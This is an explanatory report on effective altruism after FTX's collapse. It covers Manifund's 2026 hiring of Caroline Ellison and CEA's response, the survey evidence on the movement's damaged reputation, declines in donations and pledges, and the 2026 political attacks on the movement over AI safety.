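Robinson moved to CEA as chief executive in early 2024 and published his lessons from EV that October. In his experience, EV and many other effective altruist organisations had favoured people who shared their values far too much and given too little weight to expertise. He still thought that shared values and general intelligence mattered most for some work, but told a commenter that the hard part was identifying that work in advance.

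The break-up did little to reduce the concentration of power that had worried Cremer and others. Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, objected that EV's American board, which was overseeing the reforms, consisted entirely of current and former Open Philanthropy staff. The movement now depended on Open Philanthropy's funding more than ever. Giving each project its own board partly answers Plant's objection but doesn't bring in new donors. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) still called Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grant-maker, with about $840 million in grants in 2025.

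Oliver Habryka went further and argued that the movement's integrity had got worse since the collapse, which is difficult to check. EV's controls certainly improved, since the Commission credited it with stronger finance and legal teams and firmer policies. But those policies govern how a charity handles money and conflicts of interest, and Habryka's complaint was about whether people are honest with one another.

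### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

In September 2026 a hire at a much smaller organisation tested how the movement would now treat someone from FTX. Manifund is an online platform that matches donors with charitable projects, many of them in AI safety. On 11 September Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research. A judge had sentenced her to two years in prison for her part in the fraud, and she was free by January 2026.

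Caroline Ellison had already been working at Manifund for two months under the name "Carol", writing posts and helping users. According to *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), she began a work trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August. Ellison said she had not wanted to announce the job publicly and then lose it a month later. Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception" but still endorsed it, because he thought it was fairly common for well-known people to work under another name.

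Some of his reasons for hiring Ellison were personal. He liked her old blog and had invited her to Manifest, a festival he helps to organise, mainly to meet her, and there she asked him about joining his team. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given his previous company its early money and paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. He believed in redemption and thought she had earned a chance at it by admitting her guilt, helping creditors recover money and serving her sentence. Manifund also needed capable people, and Ellison understood finance. She had already built a tool that compared its records and found several wrongly entered transactions, worth five or six figures. He invited doubters to inspect Manifund's code, accounts and data, including her contributions.

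The first replies were harsh. Cate Hall wrote that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably hurt other effective altruist organisations. Another reader found mostly private motives in Chen's list, thought that catching bad transactions was the least to expect of anyone in the job, and asked whether Chen had advertised the post or considered any other candidates. Someone else compared the hire with Chen's earlier decision to invite the political writer Richard Hanania to Manifest. Chen replied that he felt somewhat vindicated about Hanania, who had since supported several of the movement's causes.

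Robinson, replying as chief executive of CEA, said that he also believed in second chances, but that a community someone had harmed should not have to trust that person again until they had earned it. He thought that going so quickly from prison for financial crime to a job with influence over charitable money was far too large a step. CEA would not give a finance role to anyone with a recent fraud conviction, whatever the effect on its reputation. He remembered people losing years of work and tens of millions of dollars during his time at EV, and had concluded that the community trusted people too easily and too fast. He feared that Manifund was making the same mistake. CEA would therefore stop giving Manifund a platform in its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its conferences, "for the foreseeable future".

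Chen and Robinson disagreed most about whose decision it was. Chen asked people to judge Manifund by its results, which is fair to someone deciding whether to donate through it. Robinson objected that two people had made a choice that would harm many others, even if Ellison's work was flawless. Critics had said much the same of the movement's leaders in 2022, when a few people's closeness to Bankman-Fried put everyone's reputation at risk. Chen replied that he had not expected anyone to take the hire as representing all of effective altruism. Manifund had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million a year, in a movement that by his rough estimate moved between $1 billion and $10 billion, but he should have expected that reaction after four years of headlines about FTX.

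CEA had responded to FTX's collapse in November 2022 with seven conditional sentences. This time its chief executive took a position under his own name within two weeks, gave his reasons and attached a consequence. This case was easier, since a court had already established what Ellison did and CEA had no money from Manifund to lose. The response also showed the limits of CEA's power, since Robinson acknowledged that Manifund could hire whomever it liked. Nobody outside had publicly identified "Carol" before Chen and Ellison chose to reveal who she was.

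### The lawsuit and the months since

FTX's bankruptcy estate was also suing Manifund. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, traced the dispute to March 2022, when Chen's prediction-market company, Manifold Markets, applied to the Future Fund for $500,000 to set up a charity programme. The estate sued Manifold in 2024 for the return of $508,000. In July 2025 it added Manifund to the suit and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. Piancey did not object to hiring a reformed criminal, but thought employing Ellison during this dispute cast doubt on Chen's judgement.

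Chen answered that most of the $500,000 had already gone to charities chosen by successful traders on Manifold, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 to Rethink Priorities. He had offered the estate what was left. He compared this with Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which by his figures received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and eventually returned about $1.7 million. Partial repayment was therefore not unusual, although EV had paid back everything. Manifund could hardly repay in full from its own resources. It held $6 million to $8 million, but nearly all of that was in donors' accounts or set aside for particular projects. Its free assets were around $400,000, enough to operate for three to six months and roughly a quarter of what the estate was demanding.

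The hire put even that at risk. On 12 September, the day after the announcement, Chen wrote on X that it "might be lights out for Manifund" (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). He called CEA's measures "entirely reasonable", apologised for making its staff's lives harder and hoped to regain its trust. When a Forum member urged him to return the Future Fund's money, he said he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the lawsuit. He was open to full repayment if Manifund could then work with Ellison in a role the community accepted. He feared most people would avoid Manifund anyway, and set up a poll to find out. On 23 November Jacobin ran a photograph of Ellison with a caption about her recent hiring and the "considerable uproar" it had caused.

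On the same day, Nathan Young, a long-standing member of the movement, asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) what lessons grant-makers should take from the Future Fund. He worried that the freewheeling grant-making of 2022 was coming back, and wrote that the movement still had too little capacity to investigate its billionaires and large organisations. In hindsight, he thought Open Philanthropy should have set money aside to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, however awkward that would have been. He invited investigative journalists to apply to the Lightcone Commons grant programme.

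Chen, one of those who replied, questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep the names of its outside grant-makers private, and noted that Manifund publishes the names of its own. He also proposed a kind of court for the AI safety community, which would hear allegations against community members and publish its verdicts and reasoning.

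## What surveys and later coverage show about the damage to reputation

People who objected when Manifund hired Ellison assumed that FTX could still hurt other effective altruist organisations in 2026. Researchers had been trying to measure that harm since the month after the collapse. Most of the survey evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, which is part of the movement. Its surveys found considerable damage to effective altruism's reputation among members, but much less among the general public, most of whom had never heard of it.

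### Members in December 2022

Rethink Priorities was already surveying effective altruists when FTX failed, and in December 2022 it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis. 1,312 people answered them before the survey closed on 1 January. Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community out of 10, and how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average was 0.54 points lower after the collapse, and the median fell from 8 to 7. People may misremember how satisfied they were before a scandal, but a comparison of main survey responses from before and after the news broke also showed satisfaction falling, among both more and less engaged members.

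Members disagreed about whether a half-point fall in satisfaction was large. West (2023), then interim managing director of CEA, collected the available surveys for the organization that June in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* He put the fall at 0.5 to 1 point and concluded that FTX had not changed attitudes to the movement very much overall. One reader replied that scores on satisfaction scales like this one usually range from about 7 to 9.5, because somebody who would rate a community 3 has probably left it. On that view, the fall was between a fifth and two-fifths of the usual range.

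A Rethink Priorities researcher then posted a breakdown of the 951 people who had given ratings for both dates. Satisfaction had fallen for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and risen for 4%. Of those whose rating fell, two-thirds had dropped by one point, 22% by two, and the rest by three to five. Their average drop was therefore about a point and a half, while the average for the whole sample was smaller because more than half the ratings had not changed.

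The researcher also estimated that 69.3% of people would say they had been happier before the collapse if they had to choose. This figure combines the 42.7% whose rating fell with half of those whose rating stayed the same, which adds 26.6%. A result of 50% would have meant no effect. The gap corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a medium-sized effect, though the researcher advised readers to consider what a point meant to them rather than rely on the label.

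In the same survey, 58% of members said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the organisations' leaders. Only 25% had new concerns about its principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had none. Some 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda staff. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, though CEA was the least trusted of the three.

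Opinion on what to do next was more divided. Some 47% of members thought the community had responded well so far and 21% disagreed, though they were asked only weeks after its leaders had gone quiet. On whether the community should look very different as a result, 39% agreed and 42% disagreed. Those who prioritised longtermist causes, which the Future Fund had supported, were less worried than those who favoured work on global poverty. Men were less likely than other respondents to want major change.

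The crisis had made 38% of respondents less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. West left this finding out of his summary, but it may have mattered more for the movement's growth.

### The follow-up a year later

The December survey came too early to record the reaction to some of the worst news. TIME did not report the early warnings about Bankman-Fried until March 2023, and one Forum member expected that a survey that month would look much worse. Rethink Priorities surveyed members again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, but this time only 398 people took part. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 at the end of 2022. (West had given a higher figure for 2022, about 7.5, so the change within this report is more reliable than a comparison between the two.)

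On average, the 2023 respondents also remembered being less satisfied shortly after the collapse than they were when surveyed. But those whose 2022 answers the researchers could identify remembered a rating of about 6.9, when they had given about 7.4. Although they may have misremembered, the researchers thought it more likely that they had in mind a later low point, after more of the story had come out, and that satisfaction had recovered a little since then.

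Among members, 46% wanted the community to change further because of FTX, and 26% disagreed. When asked whether the community had a "vacuum of leadership", 41% agreed and 22% disagreed, though one of the researchers put little weight on this because the wording was somewhat leading. FTX was no longer the main complaint. Among the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the community's choice of causes and 20% its leadership. The complaints about FTX and leadership overlap, since some of the dissatisfaction with leaders concerned their role in controversies such as FTX.

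Both surveys could miss the people FTX affected most, because people who leave a movement rarely fill in its questionnaires. Suppose 90 members rate a community 7 and ten rate it 3, for an average of 6.6. If those ten leave, the average in the next survey will rise to 7, although nobody has become happier. Rethink Priorities acknowledged the problem but noted that angry members might be more eager to respond. West said that people who care little about the movement may not follow its scandals closely enough to be upset by them. Nobody has interviewed a sample of those who left, so the size of the error is unknown.

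### Students and the general public

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Most had not come across it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

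The students' answers probably understate the harm. As one Forum member pointed out, a person can define effective altruism correctly, remember hearing of it in a lecture and still think worse of it because of FTX. Asking students directly about concerns or negative opinions would have revealed this.

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, before the collapse, weighted to represent the US population. About 19% claimed to have heard of the movement, but according to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, only 2.6% passed the strictest checks, and even that figure was probably too high. In a survey after the collapse, about 16% claimed to know of it, so the scandal had evidently not made effective altruism widely known.

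In 2024, Rethink Priorities began *Pulse*, a larger repeated survey. The researchers set quotas for different groups, then adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, income, education, party and other characteristics. To test how far people exaggerate what they know, they also listed an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% said they had heard of. Anyone who claimed to understand effective altruism therefore had to explain it, and the researchers judged the explanations by two standards. The loose standard accepted a vague reference to the movement's core ideas, while the strict one required an unmistakable reference or a mention of someone connected with the movement.

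| | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 4,890 | about 5,600 |
| Said they had heard of effective altruism | 12% | 12% |
| Passed the loose test | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Passed the strict test | under 1% | under 1% |
| Had not heard of it, but liked a short description | 64% | 57% |
| Had not heard of it, and disliked the description | 9% | 7% |
| Said they had heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |
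| Said they had heard of Bankman-Fried | 22% | 20% |

More Americans claimed to recognise Bankman-Fried than effective altruism. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) found that, among people who passed the strict test in 2024, 51% viewed effective altruism positively and 38% negatively. Nine of them mentioned FTX when explaining their view, and all nine were negative. They made up more than half of the critics, and only about a fifth of the rest of the group were negative. But the whole group had just 39 people, so the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points either way.

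*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) found that 65–70% of those who knew of effective altruism viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, with no reliable change from the year before. Under the strict test, respondents who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Under the loose test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. West had reported a gap in the same direction in surveys from early 2023, but its size was very uncertain.

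One of the researchers warned against concluding that hearing about FTX lowers a person's opinion by about a point, because some people may have learned of effective altruism only through the scandal and so had no earlier good opinion to lose. People who follow financial news may also differ from others in ways that affect how they see a movement of philosophers and technologists. Surveying the same people before and after they learned of the connection could separate these explanations, but Pulse takes a new sample each time. The 2025 wave appears to be the latest.

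### Donations, pledges and engagement

A pseudonymous Forum member thought the movement had drawn too much comfort from opinion surveys, and looked instead at what people had done. In October 2023, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) brought together public figures from CEA, Giving What We Can and EA Funds, a platform for donating to funds for particular causes.

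| Measure | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Donors using EA Funds each month | more than a year earlier, every month | about 10% fewer in early 2023, 20% fewer by September |
| Rise in those donors from November to December | 36% on average, 2017–2021 | 6% in 2022 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | rate in 2022 | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Subscribers to the movement's newsletter | gained 289 a month | lost 153 a month |
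| Logged-in Forum users | up 143% in the year to October 2022 | unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

Donations through EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% lower than in the same period of 2022 and 57% lower than in 2021. In early 2022, only one of the 19 Google searches most often linked with "effective altruism" was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023 there were eight, four of them about FTX.

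The timing of the decline suggests a link to FTX, but other events in the same months may also have contributed. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the organisation, and probably the whole movement, had grown unusually fast in the second half of 2022, so some decline was likely anyway. 80,000 Hours' figures for website visits, podcast listening and requests for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. She also noted that it had spent little on marketing at the end of 2022. Another person answered that public interest in AI risk had soared in 2023, so a movement known for working on it should have grown quickly, and that if its numbers were merely flat, something must have been holding them down.

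Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, replied that he thought FTX had done more damage than most members realised, but that the post overstated it. Pledges always jump around New Year and after publicity, and falling technology and crypto markets had made large donors poorer since early 2022. Still, his daily records showed a sharp drop in new pledgers and donors in mid-November, which a slow economic decline would not explain.

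Part of that drop occurred because EV's board had told Giving What We Can to pause its giving-season campaigns during the crisis, so some people who might have pledged were never asked. The December 2022 figures are therefore a poor measure of reputation. Freeman was more worried that committed supporters, who had always brought in new ones, had become less willing to speak up for the movement. The member surveys support his concern. In the follow-up, 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Only about 3% had stopped donating to EA projects altogether.

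Freeman's account explains how the scandal could slow effective altruism's growth even though most Americans never connected the two. This could happen without many outsiders turning against the movement, because members felt awkward about recommending it to friends and some people close to taking a pledge, which often follows a long period of thought, decided to keep their distance.

### The people general surveys miss

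When the first Pulse results came out, a Forum reader asked why the general public's opinion mattered. The reader argued that effective altruists try to persuade politicians, technology companies, scientists and rich donors, who were much more likely to have followed the FTX story. Someone had raised the same problem with West in 2023, suggesting that AI researchers, academics and technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area might have a much worse opinion of effective altruism than either its members or the public.

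A national sample contains too few policymakers to measure their views. David Moss, one of the Pulse researchers, agreed that surveys of such groups would be valuable and offered to run them if someone would pay. He defended the broader survey because elites find it hard to act against public opinion and partly share it. That is a good reason to keep running Pulse, but it does not help to estimate what people in Washington thought after November 2022.

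The evidence on these groups is mostly anecdotal. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and found this plausible, but he guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much their colleagues cared about the movement's troubles. Fundraisers at EV's projects told him that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding community-building, a few had given more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. He thought that fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered. These reports came from people who were still in touch with their donors, so they are weak evidence about donors who had never made contact or had stopped replying.

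Pulse suggests that the objection is important. In 2025, people who had attended a leading university were more likely than other university attendees to know of effective altruism, and awareness also rose with income. If knowledge of FTX is concentrated among the same people, national averages will understate the damage in the circles where the movement recruits and raises money.

### The attacks of 2026

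In September 2026 effective altruism became a target of the US government, for reasons that had little to do with FTX. Several leading figures in AI had called for slower development because they feared a catastrophe. President Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, blamed the push for AI safety on a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, included groups linked to the movement in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner mentioned Bankman-Fried's conviction only briefly, as background.

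The posts were part of a wider effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy, which Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Critics of the attacks thought the administration wanted to distract people from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

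Writers elsewhere attacked the movement from other directions:

- Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued in October that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it as a justification for hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy.
- Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thought it had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.
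- Jacobin complained in November that effective altruists' money increasingly went to other effective altruists.

The administration accused the movement of obstructing the AI industry, while Williams said it could not stop the industry because it was too friendly with it. The complaint about money most resembles the FTX debate, in which members argued over how few people controlled the movement's funds.

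Effective altruists responded more openly than in 2022. In October Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay about saving a drowning child helped to inspire the movement, wrote a reply titled *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had sent to charities through GiveWell, which expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid and argued that effective altruists had been right to warn about AI. He did not mention Bankman-Fried. In November eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described a movement trying to answer accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

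This makes it much harder to tell how much of the movement's bad reputation still comes from FTX. Opinion had begun to shift for other reasons before the attacks. Between the two Pulse waves, approval of a short description of effective altruism fell from 64% to 57% among people who had never heard of it, who could hardly have blamed it for FTX. Approval fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. By early 2025, 50% of Republicans liked the description, compared with 67% of Democrats, so the administration was attacking a movement that its own voters already viewed less favorably than Democrats did.

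The last Pulse interviews took place in April 2025, seventeen months before the Defense Department's post. If a new survey found that opinion had worsened, researchers could not simply compare people who remember FTX with people who do not, as they did in 2025. People who remember a 2022 bankruptcy probably follow the news closely, so they are also more likely to have heard officials call effective altruists dangerous. Researchers would have to ask people why they disliked the movement, and even then many might give both reasons. Memories of the scandal were fading in 2025, but that may change because Netflix has commissioned a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Ellison called *The Altruists*.
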